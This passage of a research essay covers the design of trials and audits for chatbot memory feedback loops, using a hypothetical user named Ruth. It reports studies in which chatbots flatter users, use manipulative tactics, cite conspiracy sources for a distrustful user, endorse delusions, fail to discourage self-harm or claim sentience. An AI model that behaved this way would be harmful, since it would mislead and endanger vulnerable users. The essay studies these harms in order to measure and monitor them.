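If memory shifted everyone's score by the same amount, the spread would not change. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* therefore treats a large difference in spread as possible evidence of varying effects. But equal spread doesn't prove that everyone responded alike. Write *Y* for the score a person would have without memory and *D* for the effect of memory on that person. Then

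variance with memory = variance of *Y* + variance of *D* + 2 × covariance of *Y* and *D*

The covariance is negative if memory makes trusting people more suspicious and suspicious people more trusting. It can then completely offset the variance of *D*, as happens in reshuffling.

To detect reshuffling, researchers can compare the correlation between the first and last measurements in each arm. Suppose this correlation is 0.80 without memory. If a tenth of the memory arm ended the month with the score of another person chosen at random, the mean and spread would stay the same, but the correlation would fall to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The control arm is essential because moods and careless answers keep the correlation below 1 in any trial.

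When a population average dilutes an effect on a few people, researchers can look for it by counting the people beyond a cut-off chosen in advance, such as two standard deviations above the starting mean. They can also test a group they expect to be susceptible.

### What else can change the spread

Rating scales and careless answers can create or hide differences in spread. If a chatbot makes everyone more trusting and many people were already near the top of the scale, their scores bunch together there and the spread shrinks. If participants find a forgetful chatbot tedious and start clicking at random, the spread in that arm will probably grow and the correlation between first and last scores will fall.

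The spread may also grow because the mean does. *Understanding variability* notes that biologists have seen this in hundreds of systems. If a chatbot feature doubled everyone's daily minutes of use, it would double the standard deviation too. To allow for this, researchers can replace each standard deviation in the ratio with the standard deviation divided by the mean. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* explains that the result, lnCVR, measures whether the spread changed more or less than the mean.

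This correction works for minutes, which have a true zero, but not for most questionnaires. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 0.20. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 6 lowers the mean to 4 and raises the ratio to 0.25, even though people's trust is the same.

The usual margin of error for lnVR also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. *Individual response to antidepressants* uses a quick check for this, subtracting the lowest possible score from the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A result below 2 suggests that scores are lopsided. The closeness ratings in the DeepMind trial of memory are unlikely to follow a bell curve, because so many must have been near one end of the scale.

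A permutation test avoids the assumption. The researcher randomly reassigns the arm labels thousands of times and counts how often the difference in spread between the arms is at least as large as the one observed in the experiment.

### How many people each test needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, at a 5% significance level. For a difference in means of *d* standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is about

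*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 15.7/*d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a difference in spread, the sampling variance of lnVR is about 1/*n* with *n* people in each arm, so the required *n* is 7.85/(lnVR)². To compare correlations, statisticians first convert each correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), and the required *n* is then 15.7/(difference in *z*)² + 3.

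The table applies these formulas to four invented effects of memory. It assumes a first-to-last correlation of 0.80 in the control arm and shifts unrelated to where people started.

| Effect of memory | Test of means | Test of spread | Share above two standard deviations | First-to-last correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of people move up by 1 standard deviation | 39,000 | 83,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 |
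| 2% move up by 3 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 670 |
| Half move up by 0.5, half down by 0.5 | Cannot detect it | 630 | 2,400 | 400 |
| A tenth take over random people's scores | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | 430 |

The mean shifts by only 0.02 in the first row, so any test would need many participants to detect the effect. The test of spread needs more participants than the test of means until the affected people move by about one and a half standard deviations. When they move by three, it needs only about a quarter as many. But that is a very large change, because if the standard deviation of trust is 1.5 points, these people would have to move by 4.5 points on a seven-point scale.

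The figures for spread are also too low, because the formula assumes a bell curve, and a few extreme scores make the standard deviation harder to estimate. Allowing for this in the second row raises the requirement from 1,200 to about 1,500. Even then, the result would depend on about 30 affected people in the memory arm, and a handful of participants who misread the scale could distort it.

Cancellation becomes much harder to detect as the shifts get smaller. If people moved by 0.25 instead of 0.5, the test of spread would need about 8,500 people per arm instead of 630. With 330 per arm, roughly the number in the DeepMind trial, the test could reliably detect only differences in standard deviation of about 17% or more.

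The correlation test performs well because it uses each person's starting score, but it depends on a reliable questionnaire. If the control arm's correlation were 0.50 instead of 0.80, the required sample size in the third row would rise from 400 to about 3,400. Improving the measure of trust could therefore save more money than using a more sophisticated test.

Akbulut and colleagues paid participants in that trial $20 an hour for an intake survey and five daily sessions, each lasting about 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus, for a total of about $56 per person. At this rate, two arms of 39,000 people each would cost $4.4 million and two arms of 1,200 about $134,000, before fees and drop-outs. A month-long trial would cost more per person.

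### Why searching for affected groups goes wrong

A researcher who finds no average effect may start looking for groups that were affected, such as isolated people, young people or those who chat after midnight. Suppose memory has no effect on anyone and the researcher tests 20 unrelated groups. The chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The researcher can usually think of a reason why a group with a significant result would be vulnerable, even though the result is due to chance.

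Preregistration limits this problem if it names the groups as well as the outcomes and tests.

Researchers can search more widely by holding out data. They set aside a random half of the participants, search the other half as much as they like, and test only the most promising group on the half they set aside. If there is no real effect in that group, it has only a 5% chance of passing the test, however many groups they searched. But the final test uses only half the sample. If a trial has 2,000 participants and the group makes up a tenth of them, the test has about 50 people per arm and can reliably detect only an effect of 0.56 standard deviations or more.

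Researchers should also define groups by characteristics they measured before the trial. Time spent with the chatbot is unsuitable because the treatment can change it, as happened in Fang and colleagues' trial. The final test should compare the effect in the candidate group with the effect in everyone else, because two groups with the same true effect can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result.

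### Switching memory on and off

All these tests use an ordinary trial, in which each person keeps the same version of the chatbot throughout. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, an article on media research, recommends measuring people many more times to study loops, even if that means having fewer participants. It also argues that the usual framework for causal inference can't be used because its diagrams can't include a chain of causes that returns to its starting point, but this seems too pessimistic. A diagram that shows each day separately has no such loop, because Ruth's suspicion on Monday can affect Monday's reply, which can affect her suspicion on Tuesday. Researchers can then randomize what the chatbot does each day.

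That is the principle of a micro-randomised trial, which randomises the treatment again at every opportunity. The method comes from health apps, and Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) discuss its design and analysis in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. In Ruth's case, each time she started a conversation, the system would decide at random, with equal odds, whether to give the model notes from earlier conversations. Ruth would rate her trust in her friend afterwards, and researchers would compare sessions with and without notes across many users.

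Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with a language model in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*. For five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practised by talking with simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly chose one of four review activities, which differed in whether the student received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular responses. The median student was assigned an activity seven times. On a seven-point scale, students rated AI feedback with reflection on particular responses 1.29 points more useful than the most basic activity.

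The trial shows that the method can work even when users decide when to start a session, as they do with ordinary chatbots. But students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, and the plausible range for the effect is wide, from 0.29 to 2.29 points. The trial randomised the review activity, not the chatbot's memory, so it provides no evidence about personal feedback loops.

A micro-randomised trial could also estimate how much the effect of memory varies between people, because each person experiences both conditions repeatedly. A trial that treats each person once can only set bounds on this variation. Suppose 200 people each have ten conversations with memory and ten without, and each person's ratings of similar conversations have a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance alone would give the estimated personal effects a variance of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.20. If the observed variance of these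 estimates is 0.45, the remaining 0.25 reflects real differences between people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The estimate for Ruth alone would still be very uncertain. A trial designed for one person is called an N-of-1 trial. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a patient with chronic pain who alternates weekly between two drugs and rates the pain every day. With the same variation between sessions, Ruth would need about 16 conversations of each kind to detect an effect of 1 point, or about a month at one conversation a day. Detecting an effect of half a point would take 63 of each kind, or more than four months.

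Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly switches a chatbot's memory on or off for each session. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, each participant kept one version throughout. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, varied what the memory contained, but between two groups of 30 people. It also used a language model to label which parts of the memory each session's messages had drawn on, and the researchers confirmed the labels. Any trial of memory should include this check, because without it a null result might only mean that the chatbot did not use its memory.

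Conlon and Schwardmann randomised the chatbot's sycophancy within each person. Each person made at least three decisions alone and at least three with each version of the chatbot. Every decision was about a different task, so a change of mind on one had little opportunity to influence the next. This made the comparison clean but also prevented a feedback loop from forming.

### Replies tailored to someone else

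Turning memory off stops the chatbot from following Ruth's views, but also gives it less text to work with and fewer personal details to mention. A yoked control can separate these effects. The idea comes from animal experiments in which one animal's behaviour determines what both it and its partner receive. Here, Ruth's chatbot would receive notes about another user, Daniel, who is also worried about a friend. The material would be similar, but it would change with Daniel's opinions instead of Ruth's.

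A full experiment would have four arms:

| Version | Notes the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| Live | Ruth's own, updated after every conversation |
| Frozen | Ruth's own from the first conversation, never updated |
| Yoked | Daniel's, updated after each of his conversations |
| None | No notes |

Comparing live notes with yoked notes would measure the effect of tailoring replies to Ruth instead of someone else. Comparing yoked notes with no notes would measure the effect of having any notes at all, which matters because unrelated chats alone made some models more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Comparing live notes with frozen notes would come closest to testing the loop across sessions, since both contain information about Ruth but only the live notes are updated as she changes.

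Ruth would notice if the chatbot asked about Daniel's dog, so researchers would have to remove identifying details from his notes. They would also need Daniel's permission and would have to pair people with similar problems. But the more similar Ruth and Daniel are, the better his notes fit her by chance, and the smaller the difference between using his notes and using her own.

A simpler version would yoke only the chatbot's stance. If Daniel's chatbot criticised his friend in the first two conversations and defended him in the third, Ruth's chatbot would criticise and defend her friend in the same order, whatever she said. Both users would hear equal amounts of criticism, but only Daniel's chatbot would be responding to its user's opinions.

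No published chatbot trial appears to have had a yoked arm. The closest equivalent is in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, where a chatbot that made up facts regardless of the user's opinion misled fewer simulated users than a sycophantic one. Rahman and colleagues' experiment on stock rankings compared tailored arguments with untailored ones but never showed participants arguments tailored to someone else, so the result could partly reflect the appeal of hearing about anyone's values and circumstances, not just the participant's own.

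### Memory can be wiped but a belief cannot

The main problem with switching designs is that the effect of one session can carry over into the next. A researcher can delete the chatbot's notes, but Ruth still remembers last week's conversation. She may repeat her suspicion in the first message of a session where the chatbot has no memory, which would give it back much of the information the researcher deleted.

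We can use the accumulation formula from earlier to calculate how much this matters. Suppose each conversation with memory adds 1 point to Ruth's distrust, conversations without it add nothing, and 90% of the total survives until the next conversation. If the two kinds alternate, her distrust eventually settles at 5.26 points after conversations with memory and 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 after those without. The trial would find a difference of about half a point, even though Ruth's distrust would approach 10 points if she always had memory and would be zero if she never did.

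| | 20% survives until the next conversation | 90% survives |
|---|---|---|
| Difference found by strict alternation | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Difference found by random switching | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between always and never having memory | 1.25 | 10 |

Random switching correctly estimates the effect of a single session because both kinds of session are equally likely to follow any history, so distrust left over from earlier conversations is the same on average and cancels out in the comparison. This is why Louie and colleagues could do without washout periods, the breaks that trials with fixed treatment periods use to let earlier effects fade. But the immediate effect of 1 point is much smaller than the effect after months of use if most of each session's effect persists into later sessions.

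Longer breaks would not help much in that case, because Ruth would need about 22 conversations without memory before 90% of the accumulated distrust faded. If she had ended the friendship in the meantime, no break would be long enough.

A better solution is to randomise both which conversations use memory and how often each person gets it. Some people could have memory in 80% of their conversations and others in 20%. In the example where 90% of the effect survives between conversations, average distrust would approach 8 points in the first group and 2 in the second. Comparing conversations with and without memory within each group would still show an immediate effect of 1 point, and researchers could combine the two results to estimate how much of the effect survives. For outcomes that can't be reversed, such as losing a friend, only the comparison between groups would be valid.

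Carry-over is a realistic concern because there is evidence that chatbots have lasting effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same design as Fang and colleagues'. In the group assigned personal topics, 43.1% of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 9.6% among people who could talk about anything. The paper reports that this support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. If a preference for confiding in a chatbot lasts, participants will still have it when a trial switches them to another version.

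Participants would also notice the switching, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. If the chatbot remembered Ruth's friend on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, Ruth might be annoyed, and her ratings would partly reflect that annoyance. Researchers could reduce this effect by letting the chatbot keep harmless facts, such as the friend's name, and switching only the notes about Ruth's feelings and suspicions.

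### Recording the direction of a change

Researchers can sometimes keep opposite changes from cancelling out by scoring each person's change relative to the side they started on, as Rathje and colleagues did with extremity. If a chatbot pushes everyone half a standard deviation further in the direction they already lean, about 63 people per arm are enough to detect the effect with this scoring.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, developed a more detailed version of this approach. In their experiment, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read a short AI response, and rated them again. The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign showed which side the person was on. They then calculated

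belief shift = *a* × (later belief − earlier belief)

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. A positive result means that the person moved towards the AI's position. A separate measure records whether the person changed sides. Together with the starting belief, these give five categories:

| Category | What happened | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | The AI agreed, and the person became more certain | 28.7% |
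| Flip | The AI disagreed, and the person changed sides | 21.0% |
| Weakening | The AI disagreed, and the person kept their view but became less certain | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | The person gave the same rating | 22.1% |
| Deviation | The person moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

A yes-or-no question would have missed the reinforcement and weakening, which made up more than a third of all responses. If Ruth's suspicion that her friend was losing interest rose from 60 to 85 after the chatbot agreed with her, she would answer yes both before and after the conversation.

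The share of deviations is probably an overestimate. Some participants misread the AI's position, and deviations fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues used the position participants thought it had taken. The experiment also had no group that rated the claims twice without reading a response, and a change of a single point counted as movement. A trial of chatbots would need such a group and a minimum change set in advance.

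In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a simpler scheme in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for a position on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers recorded whether views strengthened among people who were neutral or already agreed, and whether people who disagreed flipped. They did not measure weakening separately, so someone who moved from 10 to 45 on the scale counted the same as someone who had not moved.

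### What people do as well as what they say

That study also measured behaviour. Participants could agree to sign a petition or speak to an adviser, and could give up part of a bonus to support a cause, make an investment or try a supplement. The causes and products were invented, but participants did not know this at the time.

Beliefs and behaviour did not always change together. In the policy experiments, talking with the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. In the health experiments, neither kind of behaviour differed significantly between the model and the cards, even though beliefs did. Participants in India were more willing than others to act on health and policy topics, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Researchers who measured only beliefs or only actions could easily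 have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

People's reports of what helped them can contradict their behaviour. After the review activity they rated most useful, students in Louie and colleagues' study used strong questions less often in their next practice session. This was one of four skills the researchers tested, so the result may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on self-reports.

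Conlon and Schwardmann measured demand for a chatbot by letting participants choose whether to use the same one in a later conversation. They honoured one such choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less likely to choose it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. Cheng and colleagues, who asked people what they intended to do, found the opposite preference. The two studies differ in many other ways, so how they measured preference may not explain the disagreement.

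In Ruth's case, researchers might track whether she replies to her friend's messages, accepts an invitation or asks the friend for an explanation. They can also make it easier for her to answer honestly. Rahman and colleagues told participants that keeping or changing their first answer was equally acceptable, which should reduce the pressure to report a change just because the researchers seem to expect one.

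### Deciding what counts as harm

A measured change is not necessarily harmful. If Ruth's friend really is avoiding her, becoming more suspicious brings Ruth closer to the truth. Researchers therefore need a standard for harm before they can report how many people a chatbot harmed.

The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when a chatbot tries to get around someone's reasoning, for example through false urgency, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm requires a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Both versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs, so a count of manipulative replies would have been a poor guide to how many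 people changed theirs.

Personal feedback loops make process harm harder to define, because a chatbot can reinforce Ruth's suspicion with polite and accurate replies. Outcome harm is more useful here, but applying it requires someone to specify Ruth's interests. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. The same ethical limit applies to any trial of feedback loops, so experiments will tend to miss the most severe effects.

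A workable standard for Ruth's case would compare her belief with evidence from outside the chat. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and privately ask each how they feel about the other. They might count harm only if Ruth's distrust rose by at least one point on a seven-point scale, her friend's answers gave no reason for it, and the rise was still there a month after the last conversation. They would then compare how often this happened in each arm, because some friendships sour without a chatbot. Other researchers might prefer a different threshold or give more weight to Ruth's own later judgement. Researchers should publish their chosen standard before the trial begins, because otherwise they could try several reasonable definitions until one showed harm, or until one showed none.

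## How chatbots and their records could be audited user by user

An auditor can study the chatbot's side of a personal feedback loop without recruiting anyone, by asking it the same question again with different information about the user. The user's side is harder to study because conversation records show what people wrote next, but seldom what they did after closing the app.

### Asking the same question with a different history

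Suppose that in her third month Ruth asks whether to go to her friend's birthday party, and the chatbot advises her to stay at home. A replay audit would test whether its picture of Ruth produced that advice:

1. The auditor saves the question, the model version, the product's instructions and everything the model received about Ruth.
2. The auditor sends the question many times with Ruth's full history, many times with no history, and many times with the history of Daniel, who is also worried about a friend.
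3. Graders who don't know which history produced a reply record whether it treats the friend's bad faith as settled. *ConMem* (2026) uses a blind judge like this to compare replies that differ only in one stored memory.
4. The auditor compares how much replies differ between histories with how much they differ when the history stays the same.

The last step matters because replies vary by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, used a model that can give different answers to one prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers therefore replayed every situation unchanged as a control. A simple measure subtracts this background variation:

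excess divergence = D(between) − ½ × [D(Ruth) + D(none)]

D(between) is the chance that two replies get different grades when one is generated with Ruth's history and the other with no history. D(Ruth) is that chance when both replies are generated with her history, and D(none) is that chance when both are generated without it. Suppose 60% of replies with Ruth's history treat the friend's bad faith as settled, and 30% of replies without it do. D(between) is then 54%, D(Ruth) is 48% and D(none) is 42%, so D(between) exceeds the average of the other two by only 9 points.

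An auditor who sent the question once with the history and once without it would see different grades 54% of the time, and nearly as often if the history had no effect. For yes-or-no grades, the excess disagreement is the squared difference between the two rates (0.3² = 0.09), so comparing 60% with 30% is enough. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 40 replies per condition. The longer formula is useful when the auditor measures distances between whole replies.

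Replies generated with Daniel's history show how much of the change is specific to Ruth. If 45% of them blame the friend, half of the increase comes from having a user's history at all, as happened with the unrelated chats in Jain and colleagues' study.

An auditor can also scramble Ruth's own history. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, Gupta (2026) had two small models use 400 people's earlier ratings to predict how they would rate coats or films. Shuffling each person's ratings among the items preserved how generously they rated overall but removed the record of their particular tastes. For coats, this raised the average error by 0.14 points with one model and 0.21 with the other, on a five-point scale. For films, the increase was 0.03 or less and not significant, so there is little evidence that the models used people's specific tastes in films. In Ruth's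 case, the auditor could swap the names in her complaints. If the advice about the party stays the same, the chatbot is probably reacting to her general suspicion and not to anything this friend did.

### What replays have found

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) introduced TRACE, a software package for such experiments. It runs a model inside an open-source program, so the researcher controls and records all the text the model receives. Hagar asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, with either no memory or one of nine short memories. Ten repeats of each combination produced 3,000 answers.

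A memory that the user likes a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A placebo memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect on average.

Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing articles with misinformation or conspiracy claims by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but this average describes none of the models well. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, and the other two Claude models showed no significant change. These figures count citations, and a model can cite an article without endorsing it.

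TRACE does not reproduce any commercial product, and Hagar wrote the memories instead of taking them from real users. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) studied products from the outside by having 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical prompts into their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations without any user information, the models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts.

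Personalisation may explain much of that gap, but the products also add their own instructions and features. To help separate these effects, each participant could repeat the prompt in a temporary chat with memory off. Building artificial users inside real accounts is slow. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers repeated statements up to ten times without ChatGPT storing them. ChatGPT saved memories only after the researchers discussed the topics with it, and one memory took eight prompts.

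The replays closest to Ruth's situation are in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Newer models wrote new chatbot replies for 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, from the real conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's delusion, was 15.6%, compared with 86.2% in the original replies.

Part of this drop occurred because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad original replies, not because models improved. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered again, its rate was only 50.3%. A chatbot that behaved badly once will often behave better on a second try, so an auditor who replays only the worst conversations needs to rerun the old model too.

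Moore and colleagues also found that a longer history can make replies worse. When the prompt included 350 more earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. An audit of only the latest 20 messages could miss this effect. But each model answered each prompt only once, and the grading model was 77.9% accurate, so small differences between models are unreliable.

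Replays test only the chatbot's half of the loop, because the user's words stay fixed. If a new reply had persuaded Ruth to phone her friend, her next message would have been different, but the replay still uses the one she wrote.

### Simulated users

Auditors have a language model play the user when they want to take a conversation in a new direction, and they usually start with a persona. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 personas aged 17 to 68, based on 40 sources about real cases. Each persona has vulnerabilities, such as isolation, and one of three themes: attachment to the chatbot, a belief that it is sentient, or a spiritual mission. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) instead creates 30 simulated users by combining each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with each of six conversational aims. These users talk with nine chatbots while other models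 score the risks.

An audit of a personal feedback loop would have to run over many sessions. The auditor could give a simulated user, Ruth, a starting level of suspicion and a written rule for how the chatbot's replies change it. After each conversation, the chatbot would update its memory, and Ruth would begin the next session with her new level of suspicion. A second copy of Ruth would use the chatbot with its memory off, to show what memory adds. A third would keep the same level of suspicion throughout, to show how much of the chatbot's drift depends on changes in the user.

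An auditor needs to run each version many times. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, ran each scenario three times, and only 49–62% of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict every time. The paper attributes 69% of the divergence between paired runs to the simulated user and 21% to the chatbot. Someone who ran each scenario only once could easily mistake a change in the simulated Ruth for a change in the product.

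Simulated users can show how a chatbot would treat a certain kind of person without exposing a real one to it, but they don't show how people react. If the simulated Ruth's trust in her friend falls from 6 to 3, a model produced both numbers under a rule that the auditor wrote. Her distress is also generated text. *VERA-MH* (2026) adds that it is unclear what a realistic conversation should look like, since people talk to chatbots more directly than to therapists, and that simulated users might reinforce stereotypes.

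Wang and colleagues suggest checking simulations against data from real accounts. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) made such a comparison for pushback, the reaction that matters most in Ruth's case. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, then had models write the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

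Luna mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with it. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another model judged incorrect, Luna disputed it 58.1% of the time, while real users did so 12.2% of the time. A simulated Ruth who behaved this way would correct a flattering chatbot that the real Ruth might believe, so the audit would underestimate the feedback loop.

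Other simulators came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which were tested on a smaller sample and pushed back far too often overall. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models labelled all the reactions and real users had not received challenges at random. But the choice of simulator clearly matters. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that it shifted success rates on customer-service tasks by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators in that study were least accurate at imitating speakers of African American and Indian English.

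### What donated chat histories contain

Real chat histories avoid the problem of imitation. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, which they can then share with researchers. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people this way for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The dataset contains about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, and Dash and colleagues drew their sample of ChatGPT memories from it.

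Over time, participants discussed more varied topics and disclosed more kinds of personal information. The share who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over a similar period, the share of ChatGPT's messages that used humanlike language, such as expressions of feeling, rose from about 30% to 60%, while participants' tendency to treat it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. Karnam and colleagues conclude that in this respect the model changed more than its users did.

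They also counted how often users followed a suggestion that ChatGPT made at the end of a reply. The share of conversations in which this happened at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. ChatGPT also began to make more suggestions, which gave people more to accept, so the rise doesn't by itself show growing influence. Across the whole dataset, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns and declined one in 24.6%, so they accepted about 43% of the suggestions they received. Tracking this acceptance rate for each person over time would be a better test of whether users become easier to steer.

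These findings are trends across participants, and GPT-4o's labels were right only 70–83% of the time, depending on the task. Researchers could use the dataset to study how individual users change over time, because the average participant's history spans almost two years. But a chat history doesn't record whether Ruth still sees her friend, so they would have to combine it with repeated surveys or interviews.

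People who donate their chat histories are also unusual. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for conversations and required at least 100 of them over at least 90 days. In the donation study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 people (27%) donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those donors (15% of the original group) provided data for a follow-up. The original group had already excluded occasional users.

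People who decline to share their chats may be the ones an auditor most needs to study. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of the companion app Character.AI who donated their chats with users who did not. Single people, long-term users and those who disclosed more were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates. This method can adjust for differences the survey measured, but it requires strong assumptions about those it didn't. If Ruth withheld her chats because she was ashamed of what she had written about her friend, no survey question would reveal that.

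### How observation changes a conversation

People may also write differently if they know someone will read their chats. Ruth, for example, might stop asking about her friend. Saha (2025) reports in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* that some people in one of his studies posted less, expressed fewer emotions and used more "appropriate" language when they knew researchers were monitoring their social media.

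Exporting old chats largely avoids the effects of observation, because people wrote them before anyone asked to see them. Karnam and colleagues compare donated ChatGPT histories with WildChat, a public collection from a free chatbot whose users agreed in advance to share what they wrote. Even among WildChat's heaviest users, conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. Observation may explain part of the difference, though people could also use a free third-party site differently from their own ChatGPT account.

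If a study continues after people donate their chat records, they may change what they tell the chatbot because they know researchers will read it. Researchers could measure this effect by asking for a second export months later and checking whether topics or disclosures change abruptly on the day each person joined the study.

People can donate less than a full transcript. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a program on each donor's own computer removed names and addresses before the upload. In the environmental study *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants used a prepared program to count their own queries and reported only the totals. An auditor could send Ruth a program that scores her chatbot's replies and returns one number a week, though nobody could then check whether the program had interpreted her conversations correctly.

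Anonymity conflicts with following people over time. Under the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers would keep no link between donors and their data, so they could not delete a history on request. This protects donors' identities, but it also prevents researchers from adding next year's conversations to this year's. A donor's history may also include a friend's messages and illnesses, which the friend never agreed to share.

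### Monitoring trajectories inside a company

Chatbot companies already have the linked records that outsiders struggle to collect. They could search each account for warning signs that build up over weeks, if they define those signs carefully.

Repeated agreement is a warning sign only if the chatbot has no good reason to agree. An auditor could check this by replaying Ruth's quarrel with her friend from the friend's side. If the chatbot supports whoever is asking, its agreement with Ruth is weak evidence about the friend.

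Narrowing advice is another possible sign. Suppose in the first week the chatbot offers four explanations for the cancelled dinners equally often: overwork, illness, lack of money and loss of interest. A standard measure of variety is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of replies that offer each explanation. Entropy starts at 2 bits, falls to 1.36 if 70% of replies offer loss of interest and 10% offer each of the others, and reaches 0 when only one explanation remains. But it would also fall to 0 if Ruth learned that her friend had been working nights and the chatbot dropped the other explanations. A monitor therefore has to check whether new evidence justified the narrowing.

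*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* defines 28 behaviours that a user-by-user audit could look for, including chatbots claiming to be sentient and users expressing delusions. A model's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the researchers designed the categories to describe cases, not to detect them. All 19 people in the study had reported harm or had relatives who did. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages to them showed signs of sycophancy, but the study had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show whether those signs are more common in harmful cases.

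To validate a monitor, a company would need both kinds of user. It could set the monitor's rules using one group of accounts and test them on another, with no person in both. Clinicians who had not seen the monitor's score would assess each user through interviews, because rereading the same chats could repeat the monitor's mistakes. The definition of "affected" would need to include life outside the chat, as does the one proposed earlier for Ruth and her friend.

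### The false-alarm problem

As in the earlier example of OpenAI's psychosis estimates, even a good monitor would mostly flag the wrong people if the problem is rare. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is affected, and that a monitor catches 90% of affected users but also flags 1% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged users who are affected is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%

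The table applies this to a million users and shows how much the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Affected users flagged | Unaffected users flagged | Share of flagged users who are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Running the monitor every week makes this worse. If each week's false alarms were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵² = 41% of unaffected users would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the monitor would probably flag fewer people, because many of the false alarms would come from the same users, such as novelists who discuss paranoid characters.

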